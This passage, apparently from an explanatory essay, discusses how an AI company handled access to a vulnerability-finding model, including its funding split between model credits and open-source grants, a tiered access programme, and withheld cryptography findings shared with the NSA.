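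Releasing the model to everyone in April would not have solved this, because attackers would have got it the same day. Many small organisations also have nobody who could use it. beSpacific's *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* (2026) notes that the companies behind the August letter named hospitals and water treatment plants among the likely targets. A water company with one computer technician would gain more from help installing patches than from access to the model.

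Anthropic's spending did not match the need for repairs very well. Of the $104 million it committed in April, about 96% was credit for using its own model and 4% was money for open-source groups. By May it had concluded that finding flaws was no longer the difficult part. The credits probably cost Anthropic less than their face value, but more money for maintainers might have led to more fixes than another few thousand reports.

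Access now depends less on an invitation. In October, Anthropic opened a larger programme with three levels of access, to which security professionals can apply, and moved the Glasswing partners into one of those levels. Anthropic still decides who qualifies. In April it had suggested that an independent body, with members from government and industry, might eventually be best placed to run such work. That body would resemble the review board that Liang and colleagues proposed for researchers in 2022, but it would decide which hospitals and power companies to protect first.

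The withheld cryptography is a harder case because only the two companies and the officials they briefed know which systems are weak. The NSA protects American government communications but also intercepts foreign ones, so it could use a weakness that other countries have not repaired. There is no public evidence that it is using these discoveries this way. A foreign bank deciding how quickly to replace its encryption still has to rely on the NSA's advice and on two companies that will not say what they found.
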